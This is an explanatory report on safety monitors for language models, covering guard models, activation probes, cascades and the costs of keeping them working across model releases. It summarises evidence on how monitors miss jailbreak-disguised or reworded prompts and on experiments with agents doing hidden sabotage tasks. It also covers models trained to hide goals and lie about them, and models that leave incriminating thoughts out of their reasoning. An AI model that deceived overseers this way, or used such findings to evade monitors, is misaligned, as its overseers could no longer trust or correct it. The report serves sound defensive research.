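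General models also answered many requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of them and Mistral Large for more than half. A developer can therefore gain some protection even by using a second copy of the same model as the monitor.

BELLS is an early result, from tests Mariaccia and colleagues ran in January and February 2025. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which may have favoured GPT-4 as a monitor. The researchers tested only single user prompts, so the results don't cover monitoring a model's answers.

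### Newer guard models

Since then, small specialised guards have become much better. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 guard models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). On user prompts, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.5%, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, scored 66.5%, so performance does not depend on size alone. But *TRACE* cannot show whether the guards have caught up with prompted general models, because it did not compare the two and took its labels from a majority vote of three such models.

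*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) more directly challenges the value of monitors that use more compute. In its experiments, a small classifier that gave its verdict immediately performed about as well as a far larger guard that wrote out its reasoning first. When the researchers sampled a new chain of reasoning from a guard, the verdict almost never changed. They suggest that either reasoning is unnecessary for this kind of moderation or current benchmarks are too easy to show its benefit.

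Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and all ten scored lower than they had on the benchmark prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. The public prompts may have been in the guards' training data, so a developer should test a text monitor on private examples before trusting its published score.

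### Probes and text classifiers on harmful requests

A probe is worth its extra upkeep only if it detects something that a text monitor misses. Tsatsos checked this on the four base models described earlier. The best text classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Prompt length alone scored 0.508.

On OR-Bench, much of that advantage disappeared:

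| Base model | Probe on OR-Bench | Best text classifier | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.640 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.20 |

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore responded partly to whether a prompt sounded harmful, as a keyword filter would.

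A classifier that counts characters is also a weak baseline. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used stronger text classifiers in a test of 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some of these classifiers used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The researchers trained the classifiers and the probes on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

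On prompts similar to the training data, every method was nearly perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.96. The researchers therefore built a harder set by rewriting 2,248 prompts so that their wording suggested the wrong answer. They put harmful requests into technical language or persuasive arguments, and inserted violent-sounding words into harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the chat model itself refused, typically 4.5%.

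| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (probe) | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embeddings, linear | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without further training | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The figures are medians over the 15 models, and these probes used the last token of the user's request. The chat models' own refusals caught 32.1%. The probes and the embedding classifiers did about equally well, and Llama Guard 3 caught the most, even though the researchers gave it no training examples. With 500 examples per class, the best probe scored 0.77 and the linear embedding classifier scored 0.80.

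The probes did better on harmful requests framed as persuasive arguments. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and it was ahead in all 15 models. Probes were also much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones with violent-sounding words. The probes and the embedding classifier were both trained on data that included similar harmless prompts, so training data alone cannot explain the difference.

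The amount of labelled data matters too. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two approaches on a version of GPT-4o, using moderation, factual accuracy and the sentiment of film reviews. Asking the model a question, such as whether a passage contained violence, was a reasonable baseline that needed no labels. Probes did substantially better once they had enough training data. The researchers preferred combining the two by asking the model the question and then training a probe on the resulting activations.

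Such a probe can read the activations of a model other than the monitored one. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a classifier trained on the activations of a general-purpose model. A developer could keep that model fixed and have it read the conversations of every other model. SIREN would then work across models, because updating a monitored model would not change the fixed model's activation space. SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on standard safety benchmarks, though its lead may partly reflect its training on seven of those datasets. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on regulatory compliance cases, where *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.697 for SIREN and 0.749 for Llama Guard 3.

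### Independence from the model's own decision

A monitor should also be independent of the model's decision to answer or refuse, so that it still flags a harmful request that the model has decided to answer. A probe can fail to do this if it detects the model's plan to refuse instead of the harm in the request. A prompt that persuades the model to answer would then also keep the probe from flagging it.

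Mishra and colleagues tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. If a probe responded only to the text, both models' probes would give a prompt the same score, and the score could not show which model had refused. They calculated the AUROC of each model's probe for predicting that model's own refusals on these prompts, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If the probes' scores are identical, an AUROC of 0.7 for one model means 0.3 for the other, so the result is 0.

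The median for Latent Guard, a published probing method, was 0.04 at the last token of the user's request and 0.23 at the last formatting token before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45. A probe at the later position therefore partly repeats the model's decision. The probe caught 44% of the harmful prompts in the reworded set, compared with 32% for the models' refusals, but much of this gain came from replies that the researchers' phrase list had wrongly counted as answers. An audit of 135 such replies found that only 13 gave harmful help.

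A monitor that reads only the request cannot copy the model's decision, because it has no access to that decision, but the two can still make mistakes on the same requests. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karne in which both guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording making a request easier for every system to recognise. Mishra and colleagues also cite work by Feng and colleagues showing that guard models can rely on refusal phrases as a shortcut, which is a risk when the guard judges answers.

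### Checking a written rule

Some monitors have to apply a particular rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Sadhu and colleagues found that neither probes nor fast guard models did this reliably. On regulatory cases from 20 areas, their probe's AUROC was still about 0.95 after they removed the rule from the text, so the probe could detect cases that sounded like violations without using the rule.

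To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers wrote 200 sets that each cross two rules with two scenarios. An example in the same style is:

| Rule | Data deleted after 30 days | Data deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so a monitor has to use both to do better than chance. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored between 0.50 and 0.52, about what guessing would score, but neither was designed to take a rule as input. Latent Policy Guard, which was designed to do so, scored 0.535. Even a probe trained on these sets of rules and scenarios reached only 0.670. In another test, Latent Policy Guard identified the right clause more than 90% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed what the original prohibited,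 it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

A general model with 8 billion parameters also scored at chance, with an AUROC of 0.507, when it had to answer with a single token. When the same model could reason step by step, its AUROC rose to 0.849, and it got all four verdicts right in about 74% of the sets, compared with 6% for guessing. This last result comes from 40 of the 200 sets and one prompt, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the improvement is large, and the model read only text. The improvement also fits the suggestion that ordinary moderation benchmarks are too easy to show the benefit of reasoning.

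### Sabotage by agents

The best recent results for probes come from tests on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task the user had not asked for. The monitors had to flag the steps an agent took once it had started on the hidden task. Text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning.

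| Test environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios, 700 runs) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 tasks, 3,140 runs) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The gap was much wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. The researchers say the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

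This comparison leaves out the strongest kind of text monitor, one that also reads the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded it because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence. The probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family. They were also trained on about 153,000 transcripts, and a developer would have to run these through every new model to refit the probe, although the labels would stay valid.

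Claude Opus 5.5 and other text monitors that the researchers accessed through commercial services did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the providers blocked many of the requests. If a company relies on another company's model to review suspicious transcripts, the provider might block the ones it most needs to check.

### How a text monitor fails when the model changes

Changing the model affects a text monitor least if the monitor reads only requests, since users write those. A monitor that reads answers, reasoning or tool calls starts receiving text written by the new model as soon as that model is deployed.

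Mishra and colleagues used a phrase list to identify refusals, and their results show how this can happen. The list worked well enough on most of their 15 models. But OLMoE-1B-7B often began a compliant answer with "As an AI", which the list counted as a refusal, and Qwen2.5-3B often refused by changing the subject, which the list counted as an answer. On prompts where models disagreed, most of the labels for these two models were wrong. The software reported no error, and the researchers found the problem only through an audit.

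Guard models are more flexible than a phrase list, but they can still fail on unfamiliar kinds of output. Wu and colleagues tested guards on text from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and from versions of both altered to stop them refusing. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The last row of the table gives the approximate score of a monitor that flags everything, calculated from the share of unsafe items in each column.

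| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Flag everything | 73% | 63% | 62% |

WildGuard was among the better guards on prompts but did worse on reasoning than a monitor that flags everything. YuFeng-XGuard's score dropped only slightly. Scores were higher on prompts than on reasoning or answers partly because a larger share of the prompts were unsafe, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The unsafe shares of reasoning and answers are almost equal, so they cannot explain the gap between those two. Most guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but Llama Guard 4 scored 69.1%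 in English and 57.4% in Chinese.

TRACE shows that a good score on prompts is weak evidence that a guard will handle a new model's reasoning well. It compares guards on one group of models and does not follow a guard through an update, so it cannot show how much accuracy a guard would lose after a particular change of model.

Good results on a developer's own validation data can also be misleading. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes one team's entry in a competition that included classifying the safety of model output. The team's trained text classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the test set. A different method did better, at 0.66. It used a language model to judge whether the request was harmful, then searched the output for refusals using more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. But this method misses harm in the body of the output, and it depends on the model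 continuing to refuse in familiar words.

Sometimes a monitor fails to produce any verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes monitors that reason before scoring and use up their token limit before they produce a valid score. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as safe, harmful text gets through. A new model that writes longer or more complicated answers could plausibly make missing scores more common. The paper proposes statistical tests that raise an alarm when the monitor's outputs start to differ from earlier ones, so that the developer knows to revalidate the monitor.

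Written reasoning may also become less informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several cases where developers accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning during training, which could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. They add that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down the steps. A monitor that depends on written reasoning could then miss more misbehaviour, even if it judges the text it receives as accurately as before.

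### Lies that text cannot settle

Text is enough when the evidence is in the conversation. A request for malware, an answer that explains how to make it, and a tool call that deletes the wrong files are all visible in text. So is a false statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript. A weak monitor may miss these, but a better one could catch them from the same text.

Text is not enough when the monitor's judgment depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a different hidden goal. Both deny having the first version's goal, so the first is lying and the second is telling the truth, but with the reasoning removed their transcripts have the same structure. A probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, probes scored between 0.904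 and 0.997 on five, and the lowest score on the other three was 0.63.

Even here, a developer may not need activations. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its probabilities for the two possible replies. This method reached a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as one of their best probes (0.908), but it requires the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary transcript does not contain.

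A text monitor can catch other lies without access to the model's internals if it has the relevant knowledge. The researchers also tested false answers that Chinese models gave to politically sensitive questions. They assumed that the only available monitors were Chinese models that would repeat the same falsehoods. That assumption made internal access seem necessary, but Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the correct labels by reading the answers.

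Monitors that read a model's internals also have limits. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers toward a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of these denials when the system prompt said the user was a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when it said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally. A probe can therefore miss a hidden goal if the developer tests the model when that goal is inactive.

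## What does each approach cost, and what have developers chosen?

Probes cost almost nothing to run but need work at every model release, while text monitors need little work at a release but add to the cost of every request. Probes therefore tend to be cheaper for busy services, and text monitors tend to be cheaper for small ones. Developers can usually reuse the old labels when they refit a probe, which keeps the cost of a release down.

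Anthropic combines the two approaches on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a probe screens all traffic and a text classifier checks what the probe flags. Google DeepMind also runs probes on Gemini. In its tests, a similar combination made slightly fewer errors than a language-model monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### One-off, per-release and per-request costs

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) gives a formula for the total cost of maintaining the software around an AI agent. It starts with the cost of setup and adds labour, training, operation, serving and failures for each later period. For a safety monitor, a shorter version covers most of the decision:

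yearly cost = R·K + N·c

Here R is the number of model releases a year, K is the cost of the work each release requires, N is the number of requests a year, and c is the cost of checking one request. The first year also has setup costs.

| Cost | Refitted probe | Transferred probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Collect labels, choose a probe design | The same, plus anchors or paired texts | Write a prompt, or collect labels and train a classifier |
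| Each release | Extract activations, fit, set a threshold, revalidate | Run the anchors or texts through the new model, set a threshold, revalidate | Revalidate, mainly if it reads the model's answers |
| Each request | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Run a second model |

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* also recommends comparing costs only between options that meet the same standard, so a monitor that misses twice as many attacks as another should not be treated as a less expensive equivalent.

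The gap in the last row is large. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

However, scoring adds almost nothing only if the text has already passed through the monitored model and the software has kept the activations, as Sadhu and colleagues point out. Otherwise, scoring the text takes a full extra pass through the model. Their own near-zero figure also excludes capturing, storing and moving activations, which they did not measure.

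### Which labels survive a new release

Labels on requests stay valid when the model changes, so a new model does not always need a new labelled dataset. The table compares request labels with two other kinds of label.

| What the label describes | Example | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| A request | "This prompt asks for malware" | Run the old prompts through the new model and keep the labels |
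| A finished exchange | "This answer explains how to make a weapon" | Run the saved text through the new model and keep the labels |
| The model's own behaviour | "The model lied here" or "the model will fail this task" | Let the new model act, then label what it did |

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini use labels on requests, while Anthropic's 2026 probes use labels on whole exchanges. Anthropic used one set of synthetic exchanges to train both a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and separate text classifiers, so the labels were not tied to the model that the probe read.

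*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), also reused data across models. It tested probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model, and about 2,500 of its harmful test prompts came from people who had been attacking Claude 3.5 models. A label such as "this prompt asks about bioweapons" remained valid on the other model, although "this attack works" might not have.

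Saved exchanges keep their labels, but a new model may write harmful answers in a different style, so the developer should check that the old exchanges still resemble the new model's output.

Developers need fresh data when the labels describe what the model itself did, but a person does not always have to supply those labels. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes that predict when an AI agent will fail a task, so the developer can stop the run early. The test environment automatically reports whether the agent succeeded. The developer still has to pay for complete runs of the agent, which the paper notes can be costly to collect, even though fitting the probes is cheap.

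Monitors of honesty or task success therefore need fresh labels for each successor model, but monitors of harmful content usually don't. For harmful content, the developer has to extract new activations, which takes little computing. For example, if processing a million tokens costs $3, extracting activations from 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each (70 million tokens) costs $210.

Labels can also become outdated when attackers change their methods or the developer changes its rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, describes one way to update the training data. The developer writes a "constitution" that sets out harmful and permitted kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the developer edits the constitution and generates more examples. Text monitors need these updates as much as probes do, so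 depending on one model's activations does not add to this work.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues is the fullest public account of what it takes to build production probes. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student may ask how a past breach exploited a software flaw.

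Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless security questions that resemble them. The researchers took other harmless prompts from sources including real user traffic, after removing personal data. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

The test data included prompts much longer than those in training. The researchers buried cyberattack requests in computer code to make prompts that approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A probe that averages its scores over every token fails on these prompts. A 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt, for example, would contribute less than 0.01% of the average.

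The researchers' preferred probe averages scores within windows of 10 tokens, using learned weights for each token, and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still raise the final score. Keeping the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any of their many windows can cause one. The preferred probe flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% for a simpler linear probe that kept the highest moving average.

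| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
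| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The last column combines nine error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless.

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted language models. Kramár and colleagues call its accuracy better than the language models' in one place and comparable in another. The table supports "comparable", since Flash and Pro both have slightly lower errors than the probe.

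The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave them a fifth of the weight, the preferred probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. But with its threshold set for those weights, the probe missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as Flash. Developers therefore have to decide how much a missed attack matters before they compare the running costs of two monitors.

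None of the monitors was reliable against determined attackers. When the researchers disguised attack prompts with published jailbreak methods, nearly every monitor missed more than 1% of the disguised prompts. The preferred probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

### What it cost to train the Gemini probes

Training directly on long prompts gave one of the lowest errors of any probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because long prompts produce so many activations. For example, if a model has 4,096 activations per token in each layer and stores each in two bytes, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes for a single layer. A large set of such prompts does not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so engineers have to build software that moves the data in and out. The researchers changed the probe's design and got almost the same accuracy by training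 on short prompts alone.

The researchers also trained each kind of probe from 100 different random starting points (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average and 0.3 points for the median design. The choice of design mattered far more. With typical seeds, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the averaging probe.

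A probe's design may carry over to a new model even though its weights do not, which helps developers who release models often. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite and test programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best designs also ranked among the most accurate on public datasets with a different model, Gemma-2-9B. A developer could therefore run the search once and repeat only the fitting for each release.

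The two companies give opposite advice on whether to save activations for fitting a monitor. Kramár and colleagues save them to disk, which lets them try many designs quickly on small machines. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recompute them during training, because moving saved activations in and out of storage was much slower.

The difference probably comes from the number of layers, as Kramár and colleagues suggest. For the model in the illustration above, 3,175 prompts of 1,000 tokens take up about 26 gigabytes for one layer and 1.2 terabytes for 46.

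### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A developer can build a cascade from a monitor that uses little compute and one that uses a lot. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe scores each prompt first. The system allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model to decide.

Suppose the thresholds are −2 and 3. A cake recipe that scores −6 passes at once, and a ransomware request that scores 5 triggers a flag at once. A question about testing a company's network scores 0.5, so the language model reads it. Moving the thresholds farther apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost.

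The study gives two headline results for cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they belong to different settings of the thresholds:

- **Low cost.** At about one-fiftieth of Flash's running cost, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone.
- **Lowest error.** The setting with the fewest errors sent 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the study's main comparison of methods. An appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting.

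If every prompt cost the same to check, a cascade that sent 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone, not one-fiftieth. Quoting both figures together would overstate the result.

Both results are also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that the 95% intervals overlap for most settings, so the order of the methods could change. They drew the cost curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which can make the best setting look slightly better than it would on new prompts, but they do not consider this a serious problem. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain because it follows directly from sending few prompts to the language model.

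### Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors

Anthropic began with text monitors. Its first constitutional classifiers were separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs, and they added 23.7% to compute costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that need less compute. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests about biological weapons, and compared probes with text classifiers of four smaller sizes. They scored each monitor only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, to focus on settings a real service could use.

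A probe that used the highest moving average of its scores did about as well as a separate classifier that used between 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier. The researchers also copied the main model's final layer and retrained only the copy to detect harm. The retrained layer did nearly as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. Like a probe, it would need retraining at each model release because it works on the main model's activations.

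They then used the cheap monitors as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-sized model as the second stage:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

If a cascade's probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and sends 5% of harmless prompts to a second stage as expensive as the main model, the total for harmless prompts is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the main model's cost. The best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

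The researchers made up several cost figures for illustration, including the 0.1%, because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the model. They also did not test the probes against attackers who knew about them and tried to get around them. This matters in a cascade because a prompt that fools the first stage never reaches the second.

### The system on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The 2026 study addresses both gaps by reporting a working system's relative costs and testing it against human attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

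| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate text monitors for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text monitor that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text monitor, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text monitor | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

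The last row describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. It sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted at 0.45. It refused about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

The saving comes from replacing the small text monitor with a nearly free probe. In the third system, the small monitor costs a third as much as the larger one and reads every exchange, while the larger one reads about 10%, so the cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a full check. With the probe, almost all the remaining cost comes from the 5.5% of exchanges it escalates, or 0.055 of a full check. The ratio is about 8, which matches the reported saving. Anthropic estimates the new system would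 add roughly 1% in cost if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found 1.7 at the rate for the system without a probe, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The new system also refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two before it. The 87% drop in refusals reported in Anthropic's announcement is relative to the original 2025 classifiers.

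There is better evidence that probes and text monitors complement each other. On about 7,000 saved attack exchanges, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than using either one alone or combining two text classifiers.

When a developer with this kind of system releases a new model, it has to refit or realign the probe but may be able to keep the text classifier. The developer also has to recheck the escalation threshold and the weights that combine the two scores, since both depend on the scale of the probe's scores.

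A cascade does not protect against a stale probe, because if a model update lowers the probe's scores, fewer exchanges reach the text classifier. A sudden fall in the share escalated, say from 5.5% to 2%, is a warning sign, as is a sudden fall in the flag rate of a single probe.

### A break-even example

The probe is cheaper when the text monitor's yearly running cost is greater than the yearly cost of the extra release work. The number of requests at which the two are equal is:

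N = R·K / c

K is now the extra release work a probe needs compared with a text monitor, and c is the extra cost of checking one request with the text monitor. *Doomed from the Start* uses a similar formula for its probes, dividing the cost of data and fitting by the net saving per run. It adds that a probe whose running cost exceeds its saving never recovers its upfront cost.

The dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose that answering a request costs $0.004 and a text monitor adds 25%, close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, so c is $0.001. If the company releases six models a year and each release requires $20,000 of extra work on the probe, the yearly release cost is $120,000 and the break-even point is 120 million requests a year, or about 330,000 a day.

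| Change to the example | Break-even, requests a day |
|---|---|
| None | 330,000 |
| Twelve releases a year | 660,000 |
| Each release needs only a new threshold and a check, for $2,000 | 33,000 |
| Each release also needs $43,000 of fresh labels | 1.04 million |
| The text monitor costs as much as the main model | 82,000 |
| The text monitor costs 2% as much as the main model | 4.1 million |

The $43,000 estimate is based on people labeling 8,600 of the new model's answers at $5 each. The 8,600 comes from the earlier example, in which 1% of answers were harmful.

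The result depends most on the price of the text monitor and the amount of work per release. The break-even point changes by a factor of 50 between the cheapest and the most expensive text monitor in the table. Small guard models have improved quickly, which favours text monitors for more and more services. Label-free realignment, which Duan recommends as the default repair after fine-tuning, favours probes because it reduces the work they need for each release.

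A cascade changes the comparison again. The next table applies the original assumptions to a cascade that sends 5.5% of requests to the text monitor, as Anthropic's system does.

| Requests a day | Text monitor on everything | Probe alone | Probe, then text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $36,500 | $120,000 | $122,000 |
| 1 million | $365,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| 10 million | $3.65 million | $120,000 | $321,000 |

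At a million requests a day, adding the text monitor to the probe raises the yearly cost by only $20,000. At 100,000 a day, the company would do better to run the text monitor on every request and skip the probe.

The comparison is for one model. A company that refits probes for ten models, each updated six times a year, would need ten times as many total requests to break even.

### False alarms and attack testing

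A small difference in false-positive rates can change which monitor costs less overall, because mistakes can cost much more than running the monitor. If one monitor flags 0.1 percentage points more harmless requests than another, a service with a million requests a day has about 365,000 extra false alarms a year. If a person reviews each one for $1, the reviews cost as much as running the text monitor on everything in the example.

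Testing against human attackers is another large expense. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic offered successful attackers up to $35,000. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that time would be worth about $174,000, nearly nine times the release cost in the example.

Developers may have less need to repeat such tests for text monitors than for probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared text monitors that guarded two different Claude models, and argued that the difference in models hardly affected the result because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. By that reasoning, test results for an unchanged text monitor remain informative after a new model is released. Earlier results are less informative for a refitted probe, because it is a new classifier. No study has measured how much testing a developer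 could safely skip.

### What developers disclose about new releases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both put probes into production. OpenAI has also used two stages. According to its 2025 system card for GPT-5, quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation relates to biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute examines the conversations that do. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the fast classifier reads text or activations.

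Much less has been published about what happens to a probe when the next model is released. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, so Anthropic appears to have fitted a probe to each model. The paper does not describe how the company chose between refitting and other repairs, what the work cost, or what the company does when a later model replaces Sonnet 4.5. The Gemini study evaluates its cyberattack probes on a single Gemini model, so it does not compare releases either.

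Anthropic has disclosed more about testing its safeguards in general. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, two government institutes tested several versions of its classifiers before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that its generally available models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyberattack work in real time. Neither statement distinguishes between probes and text monitors.

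Both companies have a regular place to report such checks. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, according to its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page directs readers to its safety reports for evaluation results and safeguard plans, and to its model cards for summaries. A developer could add a few lines to these documents giving the probe's recall and false-positive rate before and after the change of model.

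The question of whether to retrain monitors comes up often because Anthropic releases new models often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the traffic in Anthropic's December 2025 test. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offered only to selected partners, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the previous frontier model. On October 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a model report for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it describes as a companion to Claude Opus 5.5.

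That makes at least four more models in nine months, or about five a year, close to the six in the break-even example. The true number of changes is higher, because these documents list only some of the releases and a developer may also compress or fine-tune a model without renaming it.

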